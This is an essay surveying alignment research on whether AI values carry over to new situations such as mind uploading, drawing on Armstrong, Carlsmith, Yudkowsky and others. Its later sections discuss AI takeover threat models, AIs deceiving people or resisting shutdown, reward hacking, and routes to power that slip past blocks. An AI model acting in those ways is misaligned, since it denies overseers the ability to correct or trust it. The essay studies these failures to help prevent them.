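Wentworth and Lorell point out that engineers can often merge different networks or graft parts of one onto another, which would be surprising if each network had its own concepts. They also cite work that found apparent representations of human concepts inside networks. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that in such work, a high-level concept often behaves like a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. When a concept keeps the same direction in different contexts, a simple rule learned in one context can work in another. But the directions seldom match perfectly in realistic settings, and the match can get worse or better during training.

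Researchers also tend to find the concepts they look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that networks may have concepts people have no words for, and that most research studies concepts people readily understand. A long list of human concepts found in networks is therefore evidence of a large overlap, but not of a complete one.

The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker explanation for the overlap between human and AI concepts. Sharks, dolphins and extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they faced similar pressures, and learners may share concepts for the same reason. The overlap can be real and useful but still break down when a learner's design or training changes. On this account, it depends on developers continuing to train AI in ways that reward human concepts.

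### The argument from pretraining

Language models can learn human concepts more directly. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. It can't do this well without some grasp of what people mean by honesty or harm. Developers start rewarding it for behaving in certain ways only after this stage.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that concepts an AI already has when the rewards begin are more likely to structure the motives that result. He contrasts this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for spreading their genes but couldn't have made them want genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. They developed appetites for food and sex instead.

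Quintin Pope draws a similar contrast in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution produced creatures who want ice cream. Pope answers that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, whereas developers can correct an AI as soon as they see that it wants the wrong thing.

Pope's reply is strongest for temptations that developers can stage. Real uploads, the AI's equivalent of ice cream, don't exist yet, so nobody can correct how an AI treats them. Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on the unfamiliar case occurring in training, but it is only an argument that good motives are more likely. He says that an AI can know what a concept means without caring about it, and that the evidence for human-like representations suffers from serious selection effects. He also finds it quite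 plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange to us if we understood them.

### Serving other agents' values

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes training an AI to learn what other agents want and help them get it, rather than relying on specifically human values. LOVE stands for "learning other's values or empowerment". Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world where other agents would steer it if they could. The AI would train in simulated worlds whose agents want very different things, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one list of goals. It would later treat humans as another kind of agent to learn about.

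When an agent's wants are unclear, the AI could increase its empowerment, meaning its power to pursue whatever it wants. Researchers on artificial agents commonly measure this as

E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state of the world, and I is the information, in bits, that each carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. In a world without chance, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A patient who can bring about 4 outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and somebody who can bring about 1,024 has 10. Since the formula contains no human goals, it applies equally well to a villager, an upload or a society of machines.

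The number also doesn't measure experience, so Peter McCluskey's worry about beings that look like empowered humans but lack some key inner quality applies here. A copy that runs on any computer and restarts from backups might have 10 bits where the sick man has 2, whether or not the copy feels anything. An AI that maximised this number would favour the scan. It would also count the man's death as a fall to zero even if he had thought it over and wanted to die, so it would have a reason to scan him against his will. Cannell could answer that the AI should learn the man's values and use empowerment only as a stand-in. But the AI would rely on empowerment most when values are unclear, as they are about uploading.

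The proposal also needs a concept of an agent. One critic told Cannell that a simple animatronic robot gives a strong but false impression of agency, and that an AI working to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. Cannell thinks people sympathise with animals and even imaginary beings because human altruism rests on a very general, arguably overly general, mechanism. An AI built on the same mechanism might waste effort helping things that only appear to be agents, such as puppets.

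### Whether competence generalises further than values

Soares argued in 2022 that as AI systems become more capable, their competence will carry over to new situations much better than their good behaviour. He thought that many different starting points lead to competence, but that nothing comparable draws a system towards human values.

Training gives one reason to believe this. Suppose developers mean to train a model on weather records but feed it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. It will forecast badly, but it will still have learned a lot. A mistake in teaching honesty does more harm, because if graders prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. Training favours simple solutions, which helps with competence because a simple program that fits the evidence about the world will usually contain a good model of it. But the program that earns the best grades needn't have the values the graders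 meant to teach. A program that valued honesty would sometimes lose marks for telling a grader something unwelcome, so training would favour one that kept quiet.

The difference persists after training. A model might have picked up the false habit of starting the answer to any logarithm problem with a 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the calculations stop making sense and it looks for the error. Another model might have learned to be nice to people but also to make them depend on it. It may notice this about itself, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. Humans are a bit like this too. They try to calm their nerves before a maths exam because the nerves get in the way of what they want, but few feel any duty to stop using condoms just because sex evolved for reproduction.

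This objection is mainly about motivation. What people mean by "honest" is a fact about the world, so an AI that has it wrong can discover its mistake. Uploading, in which a dying man's mind is copied to a computer, extends the problem to comprehension. If the AI wrongly believes that the copy is the dying man, nothing it observes will reveal the mistake, because the copy will remember his wedding and thank the doctors either way.

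In a reply to Soares, one commenter argues that some values and dispositions generalise better than others. He thinks corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown, generalises very badly. First-order values, such as caring about people's welfare, generalise tolerably well in his view, and the second-order values a mind uses to weigh its other values against each other generalise best. He reasons that training through rewards leaves a system with different values for different situations, which it must reconcile to act coherently. To do this, it would look for cases in which a proposed compromise badly violates one of its values, as moral philosophers do when they test theories by counterexample.

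The commenter admits that this may seem far-fetched. Even if all learners come to reason like moral philosophers, they might not reach the same conclusions, since people who reason with equal care still disagree when they start from different convictions. The model whose values favor people depending on it might reflect at length and then manipulate them more consistently. The argument gives better grounds for expecting AI systems to extend their own values in an orderly way than for expecting them to extend human values.

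Other replies rely on how AI systems have behaved so far. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat every strange failure in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. He thinks fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that extends fairly well, though not perfectly, to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. That is a fair point against anyone who expects values to fail as soon as a situation is unfamiliar. It has less bearing on uploads, which are a new kind of being and so much less familiar than, for example, a new kind of customer complaint.

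Steven Byrnes, who reviewed both sides in 2025, thinks much depends on whether AI systems keep learning on their own. The optimists have a good case while an AI works mostly with ideas people already have, because it has seen how people judge those ideas and because judging a result is often easier than producing it. An AI that discovers new ideas and options on its own can check them against reality, but those checks don't show how humans would want the options used. People can supply some of the missing feedback by objecting, as a man might after the AI pressured him into a scan, but a copy that the AI has deleted can't object.

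### What the view implies for uploading

If the view is right, an AI would need no special training to understand the parts of the dying man's case that concern consent and honesty. It would presumably also see that a copy who begs not to be erased is more like a frightened man than an old file, but whether it cared would depend on its motives.

The concepts the AI learned are less likely to include an answer to whether the copy is the man himself. Some proponents say that a language model draws its values from human ones and so extends them about as far as people do, becoming unsure where people would have to stop and think. That would be reasonable at the man's bedside, unless later training had taught the AI to sound certain.

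A tester who accepted the view could trust a good sandbox score more than the count of 64 rules alone would justify, because no capable learner would form most of those rules. But "same character" and "same body" are both natural concepts, and an AI using either would pass every test in the village. To find out which one the AI uses, she could describe a scan that leaves the man's body alive with no memories while the copy remembers everything, and ask the AI which of the two is the man. His family would still have to say whether the AI had chosen the concept they cared about.

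## The view that values carry over only by a human way of extending them

The dying man's relatives may have no opinion yet on whether the copy is their father, but they know how to form one. They can compare the copy to a man who wakes from a long coma, ask what they would think if the scan had left their father alive, and argue about it at length. They may reach a judgement that none of them held at the start. Some researchers think human values extend to new situations only through this kind of process. On their view, people's present values don't contain the answer, so even an AI that had learned every human concept would still lack it. To reach an answer people would accept, the AI would have to extend concepts in roughly the way people do.

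### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has worked on this problem for years. He starts from the features an agent uses to describe the world, make predictions and plan. A doctor out for a walk may sort rocks into pretty and boring ones, or into those that are in her way and those that aren't. A geologist uses far more features than she does to describe rocks, but far fewer to describe rashes. Armstrong represents a model as a set of features F and a probability distribution Q, which gives the probability of each combination of features. People state goals such as "save lives" or "make money" in terms of features like these, and hardly ever in terms of atoms.

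Sometimes an agent has to replace its set of features F with a new set F′, or its distribution Q with a new distribution Q′. Armstrong calls this model splintering. The agent's old goal may not be well defined in the new model.

Suppose a hospital's AI describes a patient by two features, whether his body is alive and whether his character and memories persist. So far it has only encountered patients with both or neither. Its goal of keeping the patient alive assigns 1 to "both" and 0 to "neither". Once scanners can preserve a patient's character and memories after his body dies, he can have the second feature without the first, and the goal assigns no number to that. The features are the same, but the probabilities of their combinations have changed. In de Blanc's ontological crisis, by contrast, the agent gets a new description of the world. Model splintering covers both cases, and also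 the case of an agent that merely discovers an option it didn't know it had, such as tampering with its own reward.

Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s as an example of someone with strong but underdefined preferences. While Yugoslavia held together, such a man could be loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia, but in 1991 he had to choose. Even a very careful reading of his opinions in 1985 probably wouldn't have revealed which he would choose. He presumably didn't choose at random, but decided by thinking about what had mattered to him in both loyalties.

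### Extending a model and extending a goal

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, distinguishes empirical generalisation from value generalisation. Let U be the agent's goal. A set of features is useful for U if the agent can use those features to state a substitute goal, such that plans that do well or badly by the substitute also do well or badly by U. The score in the video game Pac-Man is enough to state a goal but not enough to play by, since a player also needs to know where the ghosts are. Empirical generalisation, which a scientist needs when a model splinters, takes the agent's present features and its observations and produces new features that are useful again. Value generalisation is harder because it must also produce a new goal to go with those features.

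An AI playing a boat-racing game may discover that circling endlessly earns the most points. This empirical finding is correct, but to see that the designers wanted the boat to finish the race, the AI also has to extend the goal.

Armstrong gives two reasons why extending goals is harder than extending empirical knowledge. First, an empirical learner can discard features that no longer help it predict, as biologists discarded the vital force. An AI instructed to avoid human suffering must not discard the concept of suffering, so if its picture of the world changes, it has to find a successor to the concept, however awkward that is. Second, observation corrects empirical mistakes, but some moral choices would remain open even if an agent with unlimited data and computing power discovered every empirical fact.

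Armstrong used to call his approach concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described an increase in an AI's capability as a change in its model of the world. He expects things to go "hideously wrong" if the AI's goals stay as its designers first defined them while the model changes, but thinks part of the alignment problem is solved if the goals change along with it. He illustrated this with a set of pictures that have "happy" written across every image of a smiling person and "sad" across the rest.

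Suppose a program learns to pick out happy people from pictures in which every smiling face is marked "happy" and every frowning face is marked "sad". Four rules fit these pictures: go by the face, go by the word, require both, or accept either. If somebody then rewards the program for producing happy people, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write "happy" on pictures. A more cautious program would consider all four rules, show a person a frowning face marked "happy" and a smiling one marked "sad", and ask whether each one counts as happy. The two answers would identify the right rule. This method works because the person already knows to judge happiness by the face, but relatives asked about a copy of their father may not already have an answer.

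### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong sorts the ways an AI can handle new cases into three classes. In naive generalisation, the system simply applies its learned categories to the new cases. The usual example is a program trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stand on snow. It learns to recognise a light background, so it calls a husky on snow a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the judgement about new cases comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system itself can reliably extend concepts from its training data, much as people do. Such a system still benefits from oversight but doesn't depend on it.

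Armstrong wants explicit generalisation. He argues that an aligned AI must generalise as humans do, because it will have to make human-like decisions in situations no human has met. He admits that this leaves out some counter-arguments. Guidance might teach the skill if people supplied enough corrections, and so might more data or larger models. Armstrong doubts that guidance will, because people would be supplying the judgements the AI had failed to reach, and it might learn to deceive people before it learned to generalise. He objects to relying on scale because an AI might become clever enough to work out what people would want and still pursue something else, whereas developers could build an explicit mechanism into its goals from the start.

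If the mechanism worked, people could give loose instructions. Armstrong's example is Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who understands that he should throw the ring into Mount Doom without anybody telling him not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and throw the ring into the fireplace. An AI that understood "treat people decently" in the same way would need only a few principles and examples, and they wouldn't have to be perfectly consistent.

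### The chief executive and the teddy bears

Armstrong thinks people extend their values in roughly three steps:

1. They notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts.
2. They work out which concepts do bear on it, and whether they need a new one.
3. They weigh those concepts against each other and reach a verdict. If a new concept has proved useful, they keep it for other cases.

He invented a case to make readers notice themselves doing this. Developers train an AI chief executive to raise its company's share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI switches the company to making half-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out the prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. The public is hostile, the government bans further production, and the company closes. But the AI planned all this so that the shareholders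 would own the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen well, and manage their social media accounts with great success.

The model splinters in two places. The first is "value for shareholders", which used to mean the share price. That price is now zero, and somebody has to compare the loss with whatever the bears are worth to their owners. This comparison is unusual but not morally puzzling, and an accountant could begin it. The second is the bears themselves, whose status is morally puzzling. An AI that generalised naively would classify them as products.

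A person notices at once that "product" is the wrong category for the bears, or at least not the only one, and then looks for the concepts that matter. Armstrong lists several, among them the use of human tissue, the possible suffering of beings with preferences, the resemblance to a relation between master and servant, and the fact that people already keep less sentient animals as pets. The use of human tissue makes him uncomfortable. He would need to know more before deciding, above all whether the bears are conscious, and he could imagine deciding either way.

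The second step matters a great deal because whoever chooses the description can often determine the verdict. Leaving out the central facts can make slavery sound ideal, or a loving marriage sound like slavery. Armstrong thinks current language models are good at weighing concepts once somebody has picked the right ones, but poor at noticing that a description is misleading. He bases this partly on an informal trial with a plucked chicken. He says people keep checking whether the description fits the situation even while they weigh it. They do most of this unconsciously, so he expects written examples of moral reasoning to help an AI that can already generalise, but not to teach an AI to generalise if it can't.

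The bear example is good evidence that people without a ready answer can still think some answers are better than others, but poor evidence that they would reach the same answer. Armstrong designed it to leave his readers undecided, and he invites those with firm opinions to adjust the details until they waver. He also grants that the outcome may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and on how someone heard the story. He claims that people seldom extend their values in disastrous ways. For example, few people conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a share price. When people do go wrong, he thinks they are more likely than AIs to end up actively evil, while AIs are more likely to end up lethally indifferent.

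### Philosophy as a way of extending concepts

Armstrong traces the human way of extending values to instinct, while the philosopher Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, finds it in a more deliberate practice. Philosophers propose an account of a concept and test it on odd cases. For example, many once took knowledge to be justified true belief. But someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, and most people hesitate to call that knowledge. Philosophers must then either revise the account or reject the reaction. Carlsmith compares everyday cases to training data and odd ones to inputs from outside the training distribution, which makes philosophy one of the ways people generalise.

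The usual method is to aim for reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and judgements about cases fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. A judgement about a case carries some weight, but a person may give it up in favour of a simple, appealing principle, as when somebody who thought eating meat was fine decides on reflection that it is wrong.

The method is easy to try on uploading. Suppose the man's son is convinced of three things:

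- The copy that wakes up after his father's body has died is his father.
- If the scan had left his father alive in bed, the copy would be somebody else.
- Whether the copy is his father can't depend on what happened to a body in another room.

These three convictions can't all be true. If the third is true, the copy is his father in both situations or in neither, but if the first two are true, it is his father in only one. If the son thinks memory and character are what matter, he will probably drop the second conviction and accept that his father could be in two places at once. If he can't accept that, he may drop the first and conclude that his father died in the scanner. Or he may keep both, drop the third, and decide that what happens in the other room does matter. Each choice leaves him with consistent beliefs, and which conviction he gives up depends on how firmly he holds each one,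 not on the method.

This is why Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants from AIs "human-like" and avoids calling it "correct". The way people want their concepts extended may depend on accidents of human psychology, and they couldn't fully describe it. He suspects this applies outside ethics too. When the scientific picture of the world changes, whether people keep an old concept or drop it may depend partly on their dispositions. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be less like teaching it mathematics, where any rational being might end up with the same practices, and more like bringing it up in a culture.

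An AI could reason in an orderly way and still not extend values as people do. The forum post *Value systematization* starts from how scientists learn to treat old beliefs as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as they did with Newton's mechanics after general relativity. An agent could treat its values the same way. It might come to see rules against killing, neglecting and abandoning people as special cases of "keep as many minds running as possible". This principle is simpler than those rules and agrees with them in most familiar situations. But it also implies that uploading the man is good and making a thousand copies of him is far better, which his family would find bizarre. People simplify their values too, but they stop at different points, and this view requires an AI to stop roughly where they would.

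### Being able to do it and being disposed to do it

Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI needs to be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and it needs to use that kind when deciding what to do. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability without special effort, since systems better than humans at everything would be better at this too. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives another reason to expect this, which is that people evidently know some philosophy, and developers can plausibly copy whatever allows them to know it. But Carlsmith adds that developers may want philosophically competent AIs early, to help with safety research.

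Carlsmith considers disposition the main difficulty, because an AI might know how people would extend "honesty" without extending its own commitments that way. Armstrong agrees that knowing isn't enough, but he also thinks current language models lack the capability. He believes that strong generalisation is uniquely human and that neither these models nor similar ones are likely to develop it. If Carlsmith is right, developers mainly have to get an AI to use a skill it already has, whereas Armstrong's view implies that they have to build the skill first.

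An AI's starting concept and its method of extending that concept don't have to match the human ones exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly foreign concept of honesty ("schmonesty") and a slightly foreign way of refining it ("schmilosophy"). The two only need to work well together in the cases the AI actually meets. Even two honest people differ somewhat in their concept of honesty and in how they refine it. A close match matters more in borderline cases, where small differences in the concept or the method can change the verdict.

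Reflection also carries a risk, because people who teach an AI to revise its judgements in the light of principles are teaching it how to give up judgements they were counting on. Carlsmith notes that an AI might begin committed to honesty, decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and start deceiving people. An AI that merely followed a rule against lying wouldn't do that.

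### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of the idea. He began with a man who wants box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this to humanity as a whole, proposing that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where those wishes converge, and it should extrapolate in the way people would want it to.

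In Yudkowsky's proposal, as in Armstrong's, the AI would get answers from a process, because people's present opinions don't contain them. Yudkowsky's AI would forecast what an idealised humanity would end up wanting, while Armstrong's would take one case at a time and could stop to ask. Carlsmith sees no need for such a forecast. People have never known where their reflection would finally lead, and he thinks they need to take the next few steps well without knowing. The forecast would help the dying man only if idealised people agreed about copies. If they disagreed, as the son's three choices suggest, the AI would have no shared wish to act on.

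*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers an alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal. The alternative would start from the moral intuitions that evolution gave to social animals, which makes the content of human values a question for biology that researchers can study with ordinary evidence. But those intuitions evolved in groups that contained no copied minds, so a way of extending them to uploads would still have to come from somewhere else.

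The evolutionary origin of values may also give people a reason to distrust them. If natural selection favoured our ways of judging because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it would be a coincidence for them to track moral truth as well. Anyone who believes in moral truth has to take this argument seriously. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI. Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy is less vulnerable to them, since people can care about a way of extending their values simply because it is theirs.

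### Whose way of extending values

People differ in how they extend their values as well as in what they value. A brother and sister may love their father equally, know the same facts and agree about everything in ordinary life, but still disagree about the copy. This could happen because he trusts principles and she trusts her reactions to cases. Asking them about familiar situations wouldn't reveal the difference in advance.

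Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" as the same sort of question as "aligned to whom?", and assumes only that the answer to each is some human or set of humans. This is consistent, but his argument then applies equally to an AI that reasons like the brother and one that reasons like the sister. A defender of the evolutionary proposal similarly concedes that shared human values settle nothing where people disagree, and so give only a partial ranking of outcomes.

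Armstrong has a more practical reply, which is that an AI assistant mostly needs the ethics of its role. It shouldn't defraud or deceive anyone, and it should obey the law, serve its owner and ask when it is unsure. People agree far more about how to deal decently with others than about moral theory. This reply works well for most of what an assistant does, and it would rule out some of what the AI chief executive did to the public. But it doesn't help with the moral status of the bears or the identity of the copy, and cases like those are why we want value generalisation at all.

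The view is more convincing as a claim about which extensions to rule out. Armstrong says that there may be no single best way to extend the concept of uncoerced and well-informed feedback, but that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. The same seems true of the concept of a person. The brother and sister would both reject an AI that applied the rule that more minds are better and made a thousand copies of their father. An AI that reliably stayed within the range of conclusions careful people might reach would be valuable, even though people would still have to choose among them.

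### Grading the method

No event will show whether the upload is a person. Carlsmith thinks this kind of difficulty may make philosophy harder to teach than other subjects where experiments are hard to run. A tester can judge a forecaster's long-range predictions about technology partly by grading their short-range ones, but ethics has no such feedback. The tester can record what people later agree on, but people may agree on something wrong.

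When a reader asked how anyone would verify that an AI was meeting its moral goals, Armstrong answered that this would follow from how the AI was built. With a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it, he said, developers could test and to some extent prove that the AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. But such a test requires a standard for generalising values well, and unfamiliar situations lack one. The proof would show only that the AI follows the theory, so people would still have to judge from the results whether the theory describes a good way of extending values.

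Some of Armstrong's three steps are harder to grade than others. A tester can check the first because she knows what she left out of the training data and can see whether the AI notices. She can check part of the second by describing the same situation in several ways and seeing whether the AI picks out the same features each time. An AI that approves of the bears when she calls them companions but condemns them when she calls them slaves has failed, whatever the right answer is. She can check the third step, the final weighing, only against other people's judgement.

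Carlsmith suggests several ways to improve that judgement. Developers could train AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably from people who had to decide a new case in practice. Experts can often evaluate an argument they couldn't have written. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their values, and perhaps even modify themselves, in a contained setting and observe the results. If the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, their considered approval is the right kind of evidence, though it becomes weaker as the arguments get harder for them to follow.

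Early technical results provide little evidence about the moral steps. Armstrong reports that an algorithm called ACE succeeded on a set of pictures in which every tank had been photographed on a cloudy day, by separating "darkness" from "tankiness". He notes that an image-recognition model that had seen enough tanks and forests could pass the same test because the case would be familiar, without having learned to handle unfamiliar ones. Also, anyone who looks at the pictures knows which feature is the tank. ACE shows that a program can separate two features that always occurred together in training, which is necessary for the hospital's AI but far from sufficient.

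### Safety research that raises capability

Armstrong concedes that a project on value generalisation will make AIs more capable. To extend "smiling" to real happiness, an AI must learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people report about themselves, and how each of these could change. It must also look for ways to maximise each candidate goal, because a goal that suddenly becomes very easy to achieve is probably a bad proxy. An AI that can do this analysis for happiness can do it for almost any goal. Armstrong intends to look for a method that improves values alone, but he isn't optimistic.

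He still argues for doing the research early. If alignment requires this ability, somebody has to build it eventually, and it is safer to give it to a weak system than to a strong one. The argument depends partly on his belief that current designs won't develop the ability by themselves. If they will, his project adds little danger, and he thinks it becomes more urgent. But some of the reason for building the ability deliberately also disappears, leaving Carlsmith's problem of disposition. The project is most clearly needed if current designs won't develop the ability by themselves, which is also when building it would be most dangerous.

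Armstrong hopes to limit the danger by having the AI update its moral concept of a human, as a being who deserves consideration, together with its empirical concept, which helps it predict the world. A fraudster could get such an AI to write scam emails for a while by calling the job copy-editing. As the AI learned more, it would realise that the emails were going to real people, and it would refuse. The fraudster could prevent this only by keeping it ignorant. The design would need some way to stop users from removing the moral concept, which Armstrong regards as a solvable engineering problem. The AI would also have to extend that concept correctly, since an AI that had wrongly excluded uploads could learn more about them and still give them no moral consideration.

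Armstrong leans towards developing this in a company, which could keep dangerous methods secret and sell only aligned systems. An independent ethics board would own the patents and other intellectual property, and could block their use. He doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself, and he points out that the board would have little power if the staff were ready to leave and continue the work elsewhere.

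### What the view implies for uploading

An AI that worked as Armstrong hopes would notice at the man's bedside that "saving his life" can now mean more than one thing. It would focus on what matters, such as whether he agrees freely, what he fears about dying and what his family would be left with, and pay less attention to what the scanner's brochure calls the procedure. Then it would probably ask him a question, perhaps whether he would still want the scan if his body were going to survive it. His answer would help him see what he hopes the copy will be.

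If he had no time to answer, the AI would have to extend his values for him. In practice, this is where the view differs most from the others. An AI that thought the question had no answer would have nothing to work out, and one that relied on shared concepts would look for the concept he already had. This AI would try to reason as he would have, starting from his convictions and giving up the ones he would have given up first. It could do that better for a man who had talked to it for years than for a stranger. But it might reach a conclusion that his daughter would never accept, even if she reasoned about him just as carefully.

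## The view that a safe AI need not extend human values far

An AI could also leave the question about the copy to the man and his family. Some researchers think developers should aim for this kind of AI, at least for the next few generations of systems. It would do what people ask, refuse dangerous acts, and stop or ask when a case is unfamiliar. People would still need to find out what their values imply about uploads, but they could do so later, with more time and better help, as long as no AI had already made the decision for them.

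### Value fragility

The view is largely a reply to an older worry. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by an AI will contain almost nothing of worth unless the AI's goals inherit human morality in detail. For example, if its designers included every human value except the dislike of monotony, the AI might find the best possible hour of experience and repeat it forever. Two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary life can lead to different actions in extreme situations, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could create extreme situations that people can't.

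Carlsmith accepts a broad version of this for goals about the long-term future that a very powerful AI pursues as hard as it can. But he notes that the usual arguments for it also apply between people. They imply that if your neighbour optimised the world to the limit, you would find the result close to worthless. AI could still be the bigger worry, because AIs may differ from people far more than neighbours differ from each other. But anyone who finds the argument convincing also has a reason not to give a human that much power.

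### The argument from alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares made a related case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith reconstructs its central argument in four steps:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high marks in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI with such drives could take over the world and get what it wants most.
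4. So if people build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will take over and make such a world.

Yudkowsky has explained that the book puts little emphasis on value fragility because he thinks current technology is not good enough to produce even a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, fun and honour but not about music or freedom. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but to be best satisfied, outside training, by something very different from what the developers hoped for.

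Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but isn't sure of it. He observed in his essay series in November 2025 that when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for reasons a person could understand, such as finishing a task. He thought this could change fast. His main objection is that an AI can have strange motives without being disposed to seize power, and that the book does too little to show that one leads to the other.

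### Refusing actions

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI developers might try to build. A "sovereign" AI would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so people could let it run the future without keeping a way to stop it. A "corrigible" AI would have imperfect goals but would let people correct it or switch it off. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online supplement to the book, says its authors proposed research on corrigibility in 2014, hoping that AIs would help their programmers even before the AIs' goals were right. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider corrigibility the better near-term aim but expect it to fail.

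Carlsmith is more hopeful, and he doesn't want a sovereign AI in any case. He points out that even one with perfect values would probably take over the world, because it could do more good by ruling than by leaving decisions to quarrelsome humans. He wants AIs that follow instructions and never go rogue, and he counts resisting shutdown as going rogue, as well as seizing power.

For this purpose, the AI's refusals should apply to its own actions, not to long-run results. An AI that tried to minimize the total number of lies would tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. An AI that refuses to lie checks only whether its next statement would be a lie, and if so doesn't make it, even if its honesty now will lead it to tell five lies later. Following instructions should work the same way. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to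 resist shutdown, since it can't follow instructions while it is off. If it checks only whether its current action follows its instructions, it will let the operator turn it off.

Some theorists expect powerful AIs to outgrow such rules. They argue that an agent without one consistent goal can be led through a series of trades that leaves it where it began, but poorer. Carlsmith doubts that this puts much pressure on agents in practice, because people who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from making themselves immune to clever sequences of bets.

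Carlsmith takes a plainer version of the problem more seriously. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and power helps with nearly any long-term result. He therefore considers four parts of an AI's motivation: how much it wants the power it could gain by going rogue, how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the rogue acts themselves, and how much it fears the consequences of failing. Some desire for power needn't lead to a takeover attempt if the other three outweigh it. Developers can also make takeover harder by limiting what the AI has access to. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would be so easy for the AI that any desire for power would be enough to make it try.

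Carlsmith prefers giving the refusals a finite weight to making them absolute. An AI that put never lying above everything else would give up curing a patient to cut its risk of saying something false from one in a million to one in two million. Developers would have to set the weight high enough to outweigh the attractions of power, but low enough that the AI remained useful.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, by Potham and Harms (2025), proposes another way to deal with the conflict: make corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to hold back. Harms also hopes that a near miss would be safe, because a mostly corrigible AI might help people correct its remaining flaws. But he said in a podcast interview with Wilbin that essentially nobody had tested the idea, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs. Developers already use a looser version. Anthropic, for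 example, shapes its Claude models with a constitution, a document in ordinary English that includes an instruction to defer to human judgement.

### Only the cases an AI actually meets

An AI's concepts can be less exact if it uses them only to rule out actions. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in new photographs with making the most cat-like image possible. A program whose concept of a cat differs a little from ours can do well at recognition, but if it searched for the most cat-like image, it would be much more likely to produce one on which its concept and ours disagree. He thinks refusing to go rogue is more like recognition. An honest person makes sure that what she says is honest enough and then chooses her words on other grounds, without looking for the most honest sentence possible.

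Yudkowsky had set a much higher standard. He argued that people couldn't even build an AI that maximised the number of paperclips, because it would favour borderline objects that it counted as paperclips but they didn't. If they told it to show them each object and check whether they said yes, the same problem would arise with borderline cases of "show", "them" and "said yes". Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular AI, at its actual level of ability, will put on it.

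Carlsmith adds that many of the worst rogue acts are easy to classify. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill everyone, copy itself to outside computers or lie about its motives. He also says he has seen no good argument for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. This is the claim that small differences in how an AI makes decisions, invisible in training and testing, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power in other situations.

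The lack of such an argument is not evidence that corrigibility is robust, and the comparison with cats is imperfect. An AI told to make money can gain a great deal from an act that isn't quite a lie, whereas a program that sorts photographs gains nothing by mistaking a fox for a cat. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty, known as the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, in which an AI blocked from one route to power takes the closest route its developers left open. He considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility, along with giving the refusals the right weight. The problem is less serious for an AI with few routes to power, so his case is stronger for moderately capable systems than for superintelligence.

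Developers also have to get from tests in which an AI couldn't go rogue to real work in which it could. Carlsmith divides this into four steps:

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions where it has no real chance to go rogue.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until there are good grounds for trusting it in the dangerous ones it will actually face.
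4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour in those situations.

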